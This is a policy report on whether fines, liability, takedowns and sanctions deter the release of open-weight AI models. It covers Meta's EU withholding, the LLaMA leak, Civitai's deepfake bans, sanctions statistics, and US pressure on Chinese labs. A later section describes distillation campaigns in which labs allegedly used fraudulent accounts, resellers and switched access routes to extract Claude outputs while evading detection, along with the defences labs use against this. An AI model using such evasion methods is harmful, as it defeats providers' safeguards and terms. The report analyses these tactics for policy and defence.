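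However, the saving is small next to the cost of training, and Muse Spark Open may not qualify for it. The Commission doesn't count a model as open source if its licence shuts out very large companies. The model could also exceed the Act's compute threshold for systemic risk. By the rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek-V3, its 42 billion active parameters would put it at the threshold after about 40 trillion training tokens, which a company like Meta could supply.

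The timing is ambiguous. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, eight days before Meta published Muse Glimmer. But in April, on the day Meta launched the closed Muse Spark, Zuckerberg had already promised new open models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Commercial motives seem the better explanation for both of Meta's changes of course.

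Law may have had more effect on how Meta prepared the release. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training, checked it against the company's own risk framework, and says the model met it. California law allows fines for large developers that violate their own risk frameworks. But Meta had published a framework before that law took effect, so it might have run the same checks anyway.

The Chinese government is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of the most advanced models. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. A rule still under discussion is a weak threat, and it might even encourage developers to publish before it takes effect.

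### Releases withheld from Europe

Meta's decision to withhold some models from European users is the clearest example of an open-weight developer responding to legal risk. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its upcoming multimodal models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. *Meta won’t bring future multimodal AI models to EU*, a report by Axios, attributed the decision to the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, rather than the AI Act. Meta had told users that it planned to train on their public Facebook and Instagram posts, and European regulators objected. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe*, from the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Meta wanted to avoid charges, fines or a ban. Llama 3.1, which handled only text, stayed available in the EU.

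Meta put the exclusion into the terms for Llama 3.2 that September, withholding rights to the multimodal models from individuals living in the EU and companies based there. They could still use products that others had built with those models, and they could use the text-only versions freely. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, where it covered the whole family because every model was multimodal.

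This is roughly how the theory predicts a company with a lot to lose will behave. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover, which for Meta in 2023 would have been about $5.4 billion, and Ireland's regulator had fined it €1.2 billion that year over data transfers. Uncertainty about enforcement seems to have mattered too. Britain has nearly the same data protection law, yet Meta planned to release the models there because it expected fewer surprises from the regulator. Meta was campaigning for looser European rules at the time, and withholding a popular product puts pressure on politicians, so its explanation may be incomplete.

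Meta has since published a multimodal model without this restriction. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists the model's licence as Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that grants rights worldwide. By then Meta had resumed training on Europeans' public posts, after the Irish regulator reviewed its plans and a German court declined to stop it in May 2025. This timing is consistent with the view that regulatory uncertainty had been the main obstacle, although Meta's commercial strategy had also changed.

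Tencent, another Chinese developer, goes further by excluding the EU, Britain and South Korea from the licences for several of its Hunyuan models. Tencent gives no reason in the licences, but all three have strict data protection laws, and the EU and South Korea have also passed general AI laws.

In all these cases the developer still published the weights. Meta's exclusion denied German companies the right to build on Llama 3.2's vision models, but Americans and Brazilians could still download them, and Europeans willing to ignore the licence could find reposted copies. Regional withholding is therefore evidence that a penalty can change where a company offers a model, but a government trying to keep a dangerous ability from spreading would need the company not to publish the weights at all.

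There is no well-documented case of a major developer abandoning an open-weight release because of a threatened penalty. In 2024 Meta and other companies warned that SB 1047, a California bill imposing liability for catastrophic harm, would discourage open releases, but the governor vetoed it, so its effect was never tested. OpenAI twice postponed gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the second delay to further safety tests and didn't mention a law. These cases can't show whether threatened penalties deter releases, because a company that drops a release on its lawyers' advice has little reason to announce it.

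### What developers say about liability

An anonymous survey could uncover some of these hidden decisions, but nobody appears to have published one that asks open-weight developers whether liability or regulation has led them to hold back a model. The nearest surveys cover other subjects. For example, *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 37 people from several sectors for the United Nations University about what makes an AI system a public good and how to govern it. With so few respondents, even a well-worded question about liability would give only a rough answer.

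In a 2025 Linux Foundation survey of people in the open-source world, 62% had little or no familiarity with the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on software security. The survey covered software in general, but it suggests that many small publishers of models may also not know which rules apply to them. A penalty can't deter publishers who have never heard of it, and some may hold back a release because of a penalty that doesn't apply to them.

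### The LLaMA leak

Meta did not originally intend LLaMA, its first Llama model, for general release. In February 2023 it announced four versions, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, and offered the weights to researchers who applied and agreed not to use them commercially. On 3 March someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The same day, another user proposed adding the link to Meta's documentation to save bandwidth.

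Meta responded to the leak on 6 March by asking Hugging Face to remove copies, and Hugging Face did. On 20 March it sent a copyright notice to the code-sharing site GitHub about a program that downloaded the weights from another source. GitHub removed the program the next day. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American host that promptly removes material after such a notice avoids liability for it. The person who posted the material can object, and the host may then restore it unless the copyright owner goes to court. Shawn Presser, who had posted the program, objected, arguing that nobody holds a copyright in weights. No court has settled that question. If Presser is right, developers will have a weaker legal basis for getting leaked models removed.

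The notices came too late to contain the model. By 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop, and copies uploaded by other people stayed on Hugging Face for months. Two US senators criticised the release in a letter to Zuckerberg in June, but nobody appears to have faced a public lawsuit or prosecution for the leak itself. In July Meta released Llama 2 openly and permitted most commercial uses.

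A later leak drew an even milder response. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it came from an older Mistral model and blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. He left a comment on the page suggesting that the user credit Mistral, but did not demand the model's removal.

In both cases the original copies had gone to a limited group of people, so the companies had a better chance than usual of tracing the leak. Their mild public response probably did little to discourage further leaks. Neither model was dangerous by today's standards, and a company might pursue the thief of a frontier model much harder.

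### Civitai and the payment processors

Civitai is a site where people share models for generating images. Many are small add-on files that modify an open base model to draw a certain style, object or person. Making an add-on for a real person takes only a small set of photographs, and people often used these add-ons to make sexual images of someone without their consent.

In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford counted nearly 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded the models almost 15 million times since late 2022. Women were the subjects of 96% of the models, and some subjects were private individuals with small social media followings.

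Payment companies got Civitai to restrict content that it had kept hosting despite years of criticism. In April 2025, Civitai tightened its rules on sexual content under pressure from card processors. Its processor stopped handling card payments in May anyway, and Civitai announced that it would remove all models and images depicting real people. It said prospective payment partners required this, and also cited new laws such as the Take It Down Act, which the US president had signed that month. The Act punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, but it doesn't ban models that can make them, so the payment companies' demands went further than the Act.

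Users started copying the models as soon as they saw the ban coming, and organised the work on the chat service Discord. In July 2025 the news site 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the removed models on Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the Oxford count, but the share that remained publicly available is unknown because the two counts used different methods and some models may have gone to other sites.

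The ban may still have reduced harm. Civitai let visitors browse models by name, look at sample images and generate pictures on the site without any technical skill. A copy on Hugging Face is harder to find and use for someone who has never heard of Hugging Face. Nobody seems to have measured whether people made fewer sexual images of real women after the ban. The payment companies could threaten Civitai's income but had no comparable hold over volunteers who were not selling anything.

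### What a hosting site can remove

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on dri.es by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, lists the main powers a hosting site has over its own pages: displaying information about a model's origin, checking uploaded files and restricting access. A host can also delete a model or close the uploader's account. When a widely used page disappears, programs that fetch the model from that address stop working, and casual users may give up.

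In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image model, from Hugging Face without explanation. Software all over the world pointed to that page, but other users soon put the same files at a new address on Hugging Face, and developers only had to change a line of code. A host can try to block re-uploads by comparing each new file with a digital fingerprint of the banned one, but even a trivial change to the weights produces a different fingerprint.

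Peer-to-peer sharing is harder to stop. In BitTorrent, a short code identifies the files, and each downloader receives pieces from other users while passing pieces on. A court can order a website to remove a link containing the code, but people can email the code or post it elsewhere. The download keeps working as long as the users online hold all the pieces between them. Releasers can also use foreign hosts such as ModelScope, Alibaba's Chinese counterpart to Hugging Face.

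Hosting sites have more influence over the largest models because these are harder to share without them. Kimi K3's files take up 1.56 terabytes, which would take about 35 hours to download over a steady 100-megabit-per-second connection. A 200-megabyte add-on for an image model would take 16 seconds. Volunteers can easily keep thousands of small files in circulation, but few people have the storage and bandwidth to share K3 for long, and even fewer can run it. The hosts' advantage is shrinking, however. Meta says that Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, can run on two Apple desktop computers.

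## Statistical studies of sanctions against states

Foreign fines and lawsuits pose little threat to a government that publishes an AI model or lets its companies publish one, but other governments can still threaten it with economic sanctions. Researchers have compiled large datasets of sanctions in disputes over coups, wars, nuclear programmes, human rights and trade. None of these disputes closely resembles one over model weights, but they give some idea of how often states change policy under economic pressure, and which states do. Researchers call the state that imposes sanctions the sender and the state it wants to influence the target.

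### How often sanctions work

*Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) is the best-known count of successful sanctions and covers 174 cases from 1914 to 2000. Hufbauer and his colleagues scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the product of the two scores was at least 9. A success therefore needs at least a 3 on both scales, so the sender must have achieved at least part of its goal and the sanctions must have helped substantially. If the sender got everything it wanted but the sanctions played little part, the case scores 4 × 2 = 8 and counts as a failure.

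The 174 cases produced 204 observations because some involved several goals or phases. Of these observations, 70 (34%) were successes. The success rate was 51% for modest goals, such as freeing a political prisoner, and about 30% for changing a regime, weakening a country's military or winning some other major concession. The scores depend heavily on judgement, although the researchers relied on earlier scholars' verdicts where they could. Hufbauer later described the standards as "tolerant" in Cato Unbound's *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*.

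Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the previous edition of the study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five of the 40. He concluded that direct or indirect military force had settled 18 of the others. In eight he found no evidence that the target had made the concession, six were not economic sanctions by his definition, and three were indeterminate. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, disputed his reassessment, and Pape defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

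The two sides were partly answering different questions. Pape asked whether sanctions can achieve political goals on their own, while Hufbauer and colleagues asked whether they help achieve those goals. Pape's question is more relevant to a government that would never use force over an AI model. But his count of successes may be too low, because we can't tell from a case that ended in an invasion what the sanctions would have achieved with more time.

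Both counts consist mainly of sanctions that senders imposed. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) includes many more threats that senders never carried out, which make up 567 of its 1,412 cases.

| Study | Cases | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | Goal at least partly achieved, with substantial help from sanctions | 34% |
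| Pape | 115 cases, 1914–1990 | Target concedes to economic pressure without force | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues | All 1,412 cases, 1945–2005 | Target gives in, partly or fully | 27% |
| Morgan and colleagues | All 1,412 cases | Target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 41% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,024 cases with a known outcome | Target gives in or negotiates a settlement | 56% |

Under the broader definition of success, 262 of the 576 successes came before the sender imposed any sanctions. However, 48% of all the cases were purely about trade, such as one country threatening another with tariffs to open its market. Pape deliberately excluded such disputes. They may be easier to settle than security disputes, so the 56% figure is probably too high for security disputes.

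*Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), the newest major review, puts the success rate at about a quarter for imposed sanctions and over half when threats are included. It also uses the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose latest release covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023 (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base—Release 4*). About 40% of the sanctions in the database that aimed to defend human rights ended in at least partial success and 15% in failure, while most of the rest were still in place. These outcomes come from public documents and the sanctioning parties' own announcements, so they may overstate success.

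Felbermayr and colleagues found that sanctions usually do serious economic damage to the target, but that greater damage doesn't reliably make them more successful. A government will put up with large losses over something it values enough.

Sanctions over an AI model would probably target particular companies or technologies, and the evidence on targeted sanctions is mixed. Felbermayr and colleagues report that these usually succeed more often than broad sanctions, but the Washington think tank CNAS (2019) found success rates of about 20% for most targeted sanctions and 40% for conventional trade and financial ones.

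### Why imposed sanctions look worse than they are

If a threat works, the sender has no reason to impose the sanctions, so the targets that end up under sanctions are mostly the stubborn ones. A study that looks only at those targets has a selection bias and will underestimate what threats achieve.

In the invented example below, 100 governments are considering a nuclear weapons programme, and a powerful trading partner threatens all of them with sanctions.

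| Type of government | Number | Response to the threat | Response to sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on the sender and believes the threat | 50 | Gives up | None imposed |
| Depends on the sender but doubts the threat | 10 | Goes ahead | Gives up |
| Doesn't depend on the sender | 40 | Goes ahead | Carries on |

Suppose a sender threatens to sanction 100 governments unless they abandon their nuclear programmes. Fifty give up when threatened, and the sender sanctions the other 50, of which 10 then give up. Imposed sanctions have a success rate of 20%, although 60 of the 100 governments have abandoned their programmes. If the 10 that gave up under sanctions had believed the threat, they would have given up earlier. The success rate of imposed sanctions would then have been zero, but the same number of programmes, 40, would remain.

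Counting every government that gives up, by contrast, overstates the effect of threats and sanctions. Suppose 30 of the first 50 would have dropped the idea anyway because a bomb was too expensive. The threat and the sanctions then changed the minds of only 30 of the 70 governments that would otherwise have gone ahead, or 43%. Researchers can see which governments gave up, but they have to estimate how many would have done so without a threat.

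Nooruddin (2002), in *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*, addressed part of this problem with a statistical model that jointly estimates whether a sender imposes sanctions and whether they succeed. He found that the two processes are linked, so studies of imposed sanctions alone can be misleading. Morgan and colleagues' data help by including explicit threats, but they omit governments that behaved well without a warning because they expected sanctions otherwise.

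### Sanctions against nuclear programmes

*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), by Nicholas Miller, is the best test of this hidden effect. It uses data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and a new dataset of American sanctions over nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring certain nuclear technology, which made the threat of sanctions more credible. If threats deter, states with the most to lose from American sanctions should have become less likely to start nuclear weapons programmes after these laws passed.

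Miller found that states dependent on the United States for trade or security were deterred from starting nuclear weapons programmes, and that the states that still pursued the bomb were isolated, inward-looking regimes. US sanctions failed to stop those regimes' programmes, so sanctions looked useless if one counted only the cases where they were imposed.

South Korea and Taiwan, which Miller examined in detail, both relied on American protection and show how the pressure worked on dependent states. Hufbauer and colleagues report that both gave up plans for nuclear reprocessing plants in the mid-1970s under fairly mild American pressure. India, which was less dependent, tested nuclear weapons in 1998 despite threatened sanctions. Miller's doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, adds that a threat can stop a programme already under way if the state depends on the United States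 and had underestimated the risk of sanctions. The 10 doubters in the table are such states.

The main weakness of this evidence is that other things changed at the same time. Two reviewers of Miller's later book, writing for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, complained that it paid too little attention to the supply of nuclear technology. In the mid-1970s the main exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales. These restrictions, a form of deterrence by denial, could also have reduced the number of new programmes. Another objection was that the book neglected the Soviet Union, which was also working against the spread of nuclear weapons.

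Miller partly answers this objection by focusing on dependence, since a general shortage of nuclear technology wouldn't obviously affect America's friends more than other states. But a state that depends on the United States for its defence may also need its own bomb less. Few states have ever tried to build one, so a handful of cases can greatly affect the statistics.

### State-backed hackers

Hacking resembles AI more than nuclear weapons do, because it involves software and skilled people more than large industrial plants. No comparable dataset exists on penalties for hacking, so the evidence comes from individual cases. The most encouraging case is China's apparent retreat from stealing American companies' secrets.

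In May 2014 the US Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, but none of them appeared in an American court. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers and on companies that profited from stolen secrets, and that August the press reported that the administration was preparing to use it against Chinese companies. China sent a senior security official to Washington for talks. On 25 September, during a state visit by President Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The United States then did not impose the sanctions, so a dataset that includes threats would probably record the threat as a success.

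It is less clear how much the hacking changed. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by 72 groups it suspected of working from China had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. This timing fits the indictments better than the threatened sanctions. It also fits better with Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, which was tightening control over its hackers. FireEye thought that American pressure and these domestic changes had both contributed.

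Another security company, CrowdStrike, said it saw attempts to break into American technology and drug companies starting the day after the agreement. Some of the work also seems to have moved from the army to China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were better at hiding. Security companies can count only the intrusions they detect, so the true fall was probably smaller than 90%. By late 2018 American officials were publicly accusing China of breaking the agreement, and that December prosecutors charged two more Chinese hackers over a campaign that had continued into 2018.

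American pressure most likely contributed to a real but temporary reduction in one kind of hacking. The demand was also narrow, since it left both governments free to spy on each other, even though hackers linked to China had recently stolen the records of about 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office.

Similar penalties have achieved less elsewhere. The United States indicted twelve Russian military intelligence officers in 2018 and another six in 2020, but Russian hackers disabled a satellite internet network as Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States also charged a North Korean programmer in 2018 and sanctioned North Korean hacking groups in 2019, but North Korea stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, according to the FBI. North Korea was already under some of the heaviest sanctions in the world, so further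 penalties could do it little additional harm.

Some of these operations might have been larger without the penalties, and nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against. Indictments can also restrict individuals. Police arrested Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, at America's request after he travelled to Belgium in 2018. An American court later sentenced him to 20 years in prison for trying to steal aircraft-engine technology. But a state can replace an officer who is in prison or can no longer travel.

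### Which conditions go with success

Hufbauer and colleagues argue that sanctions succeed when defying the sender hurts the target more than complying. Researchers have proposed many conditions that might make this more likely, but the statistical support for most of them is weak. Drury (1998), in *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, reanalysed the data from an earlier edition of the Hufbauer study and found that most of the conditions that study had recommended had no statistically significant link to success.

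*Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) tested 18 conditions by running a regression for every possible combination of them, 262,143 in all. This shows whether a result depends on which other conditions a researcher includes. Only high costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution were robustly linked to success for both threats and imposed sanctions.

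**Modest demands.** Asking a government to delay one model for testing would be a modest demand, whereas asking China to stop its companies from publishing strong models altogether would threaten an industrial policy. The Hufbauer figures suggest that modest demands succeed much more often, but mainly between states on reasonable terms. Against antagonistic targets, modest demands succeeded only 13% of the time, or in one of eight cases by the Hufbauer totals. Bapat and colleagues also found that threats worked better over serious issues such as weapons proliferation and human rights, so modest demands may not have an advantage even at the threat stage.

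**Dependence on the sender.** A state like South Korea, which relies on American protection and buys American AI chips, would have a lot to lose by publishing a model that Washington had asked it to withhold. China has much less reason to give way and can retaliate. In the Hufbauer data, sanctions succeeded in 46% of cases between states with cordial relations and 19% of cases between antagonists. Sanctions succeeded in nine of the nearly fifty cases between antagonists, and seven of those nine also involved military force or the threat of it. China and the United States trade far more than most antagonists, which might make sanctions between them more effective. But Bapat and colleagues found only a weak link between trade dependence and success overall, and no clear link for threats.

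Trade with other countries can also make up for what a sanctioned state loses. Felbermayr and colleagues cite an estimate that China and India took about 75% of Russia's crude oil exports in early 2023, up from 26% in 2021. Closer trade with China, India and Turkey may have more than offset Russia's losses from sanctions. A state sanctioned for publishing models could similarly look for other customers, although it might struggle to find another supplier of the most advanced chips.

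**Allied support.** By Morgan and colleagues' strict definition of success, sanctions by several countries succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 31% for sanctions by a single country. However, Bapat and colleagues found no systematic benefit from adding more countries once they accounted for other conditions. Acting through an international institution did help, perhaps because it makes the demand look more legitimate or makes it harder for members to drop out. China can veto any UN Security Council sanctions against itself, so the United States would have to rely on a less formal coalition. Peez warns in *The Growing Transatlantic Sanctions Divide* that US-EU cooperation on sanctions is falling steeply. European companies that run Chinese models on their own computers might also oppose Europe joining sanctions over those models.

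A threat is easier to enforce if the forbidden act is clearly defined and everyone can see whether the target has complied. Miller (2017) argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that civilian nuclear power makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly. Open weights are even easier to detect, but a state's part in the release may be hidden. If the state sponsored a private developer, it may have provided the loans or computing power secretly, and it can argue that the company would have published the model anyway. If the state merely tolerated the release, its only offence is failing to forbid it. Other governments would first have to specify which models a state must keep from being released, and no treaty does so.

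The 2015 agreement on hacking at least specified a forbidden act, the theft of trade secrets to benefit companies. A comparable rule for open weights might cover models that reach a certain score on an agreed test of hacking ability. A government could then be responsible for testing models before its companies publish them, whether or not it funded them.

Sanctions are also harder to time against model releases than against nuclear programmes. A nuclear programme usually takes years, so a sender can discover it, threaten sanctions and impose them before the state has a bomb. A company can publish model weights in an afternoon. In Morgan and colleagues' data, sanctions cases with known end dates lasted about two and a half years on average, long enough for several generations of open models to appear. Sanctions imposed after a release would therefore have to work mainly by discouraging later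 releases.

Sanctions can constrain a target only if it expects relief in return for holding back. CNAS (2019) notes that Iraq remained under crippling sanctions after it had dismantled its weapons of mass destruction, and argues that America's failure to offer meaningful relief has weakened its sanctions over nuclear weapons. China might also doubt an offer of relief in return for withholding open-weight models, because the United States restricts China's access to advanced chips largely for military reasons and would probably keep doing so even if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights.

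## Case history: United States pressure on Chinese open-weight developers, 2025–2026

In 2025 a committee of US agencies approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, together with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The Trump administration then held off because it feared friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), which relayed a June 2026 Reuters report. A listing would have cut DeepSeek off from most controlled American chips and software, because the government seldom grants the necessary licences. A senior State Department official had told Reuters that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations, and the case against the company had little to do with open weights.

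Many other companies escaped listing in the same period. *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (Koren and Spicher, 2026) found that Commerce added names to the list every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and late June 2026, the longest gap since 2008. In September 2025, Commerce had extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed ones, which covered an estimated 20,000 more companies in China alone. China retaliated with measures including broad controls on rare-earth exports. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan that October, Commerce suspended the ownership rule for a year and paused other export-control actions affecting China.

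DeepSeek couldn't have responded to a decision it didn't know about, so its continued releases are not evidence that it defied the listing. The June report may have mattered more to other labs, because it showed that a listing could pass every official stage and still stall for diplomatic reasons. This lowers the probability of follow-through in the expected-penalty formula.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce added the open-weight developer Zhipu, since renamed Z.ai, to its Entity List for allegedly helping to modernise China's military. Six months later the company published GLM-4.5 under a standard open-source licence, and it has published stronger models since. Commerce had not offered to take Z.ai off the list if it kept its weights private, so the listing gave the company no reason to stop releasing them. The listing may still have held Z.ai back,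 because it might have built better models with legal access to American chips.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and presented it as an open-weight model from the start. On 20 July Axios reported that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, but officials distanced themselves from the report. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would examine whether leading Chinese open-weight developers had stolen American companies' intellectual property, and that it could sanction any that had. He also said the administration supported open-source models, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026).

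On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the government had information that Moonshot had developed K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The business news site CTech reported further allegations that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models and switched between ways of reaching them to avoid detection. It also reported allegations that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used similar ones in Thailand. US rules bar the sale of these chips to Chinese companies.

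Moonshot denied the accusation. China's Commerce Ministry also rejected it and argued that distillation was common in both countries, in a statement that CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. Because of the Commerce letter in June, Anthropic had offered Fable 5 for less than three weeks in all before Moonshot announced K3. That was long enough to collect Fable 5's answers for the last stage of training, but K3 must have learned most of its abilities from other sources, possibly including earlier Claude models.

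Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, five days after Kratsios's accusation. US Treasury Secretary Bessent's threat of sanctions did not prevent the release, but he had threatened to punish theft, not publishing. If Moonshot had already distilled Fable 5, keeping the weights private would not have undone it. The expected penalty, *pf* in the earlier formula, was about the same whether Moonshot published or not, so it had little effect on that choice. Moonshot had also promised open weights before the threat, and breaking the promise would have disappointed users and probably investors.

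The episode is better evidence about whether sanctions can deter future distillation, but outsiders can't easily observe whether labs have stopped. A lab that stopped distilling would have no reason to say so, because that would mean admitting it had distilled before.

### What followed the threat

The US government considered several responses after the release. Bessent later mentioned financial sanctions and the Entity List. But in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*, Schwartz reports that an administration official said talks about listing Moonshot were only preliminary. Sharma describes another proposal, an executive order that would make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

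The hosting order would have targeted distribution directly, through Hugging Face and the big American clouds, which have a great deal to lose in an American court. If they had stopped carrying K3, Moonshot would have lost customers and the licence fees it hoped to collect from large hosts. People could still have downloaded the model from Chinese sites. The order would also have applied to Chinese models that nobody accused of distillation, so a lab could not have avoided it by training honestly.

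Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. They had commercial reasons as well as principles. Microsoft, for example, rents out computers to run these models. Penalising hosts would hurt companies like these, which can lobby against it, so the threat is less credible. No hosting order seems to have followed, and Hugging Face could still carry Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

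On 23 November Commerce did add a subsidiary of a large open-weight developer to the Entity List, but over chips. The subsidiary was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Commerce also listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China, and five companies related to Megaspeed. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Commerce cited a significant risk that the companies were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips. Corporate records show that Apex paid Megaspeed up to $474 million in advance in June 2024, and Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week. A person close to Alibaba called the payment a deposit on rented computing power.

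Alibaba said that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and that it would "seek all legal avenues" to defend itself, according to *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* (Liang, 2026). Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot was among the seven companies, and neither appears to have been added to the list by early December.

| Date | American measure or threat | Stated ground | How it could work | Position in early December 2026 |
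|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Entity List: Zhipu (Z.ai) | Help to China's military | Punishment and denial | In force, and the company still publishes |
| 2025 | Entity List: DeepSeek | Help to China's military and intelligence services | Punishment and denial | Approved but not carried out |
| December 2025 | Removal of DeepSeek from Pentagon systems | Security of government systems | Denial of access to one customer | Law |
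| July 2026 | Sanctions on Chinese labs | Distillation | Punishment | Threatened only |
| July–September 2026 | Liability for US hosts of Chinese models | Chinese origin | Penalties on gatekeepers | Apparently not adopted |
| 16 November 2026 | Block on remote use of advanced chips | National security | Denial | Issued as a rule |
| 23 November 2026 | Entity List: Alibaba's Apex | Risk of chip diversion | Punishment and denial | In force, and Alibaba disputes it |

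None of these measures punished a company for publishing weights. The hosting order would have come closest, but it would have penalised American intermediaries.

### Defences against distillation

American labs could act against distillation without waiting for sanctions, because they control access to their own models. Answers that include reasoning are especially useful to a distiller because the weaker model can learn to imitate the steps as well as the result. Labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but Anthropic objects when competitors distil its models without permission.

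Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese developer, MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach without attracting attention. The campaigns stand out only when someone compares many accounts and finds similar requests, similar payment patterns or a focus on skills a rival would want to copy.

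TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* gives more detail on two of the campaigns. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, so DeepSeek's share was small. Moonshot concentrated on reasoning, coding and tool use. Anthropic attributed that campaign partly by matching request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

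Once a lab has identified a campaign, it can close the accounts and share what it has learned with other labs and cloud companies. It can also check customers' identities before giving them access. Since 2025, OpenAI has required some organisations to show a government-issued identity document before they can build on its most advanced models. Labs can also make answers less useful for training. OpenAI normally shows customers only a summary of how its reasoning models reached an answer, partly for competitive reasons. As a result, honest customers can't check the full reasoning when an answer is wrong.

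These defences can hinder a company that does not fear American courts, though a determined distiller can open new accounts or buy access through resellers. In a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to get around its restrictions. Later that year, Anthropic accused Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*), more than the February total for the three other companies combined. Distillation may have grown despite the defences, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting it.

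The published figures count only campaigns that the labs detected, and they come from companies that want Washington to restrain their competitors. They also don't measure how much the answers helped. If each of the 16 million exchanges yielded 1,000 tokens of usable text, the total would be 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3. Distillation on this scale can't replace ordinary training, but a small set of good examples can greatly improve a model's reasoning or coding at the end of training. Perfect defences would force Chinese labs to produce such examples themselves, which would probably slow them down without stopping them.

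### Reported delays at Z.ai and Moonshot

The most direct sign that denial was affecting open releases came in November 2026. Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Z.ai had delayed its next model, GLM-5.5, and that Moonshot expected longer intervals between releases if it lost access to overseas computing power. That month the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips remotely. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

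Z.ai had reportedly postponed a model, while Moonshot was only predicting what would happen if it lost something it still had. Anonymous sources may know a company's plans well, but they may also want to persuade customers that the delay isn't the engineers' fault, or governments that the controls work or do harm.

Even if both accounts are accurate, two causes overlap, because American labs were making distillation harder while the US government was making advanced chips harder to rent. A lab that loses good training examples may need more computing power to produce its own, so each restriction can worsen the effects of the other. Ordinary problems, such as a failed training run, also delay models. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare labs that had lost only one of these resources, and no such comparison seems to exist.

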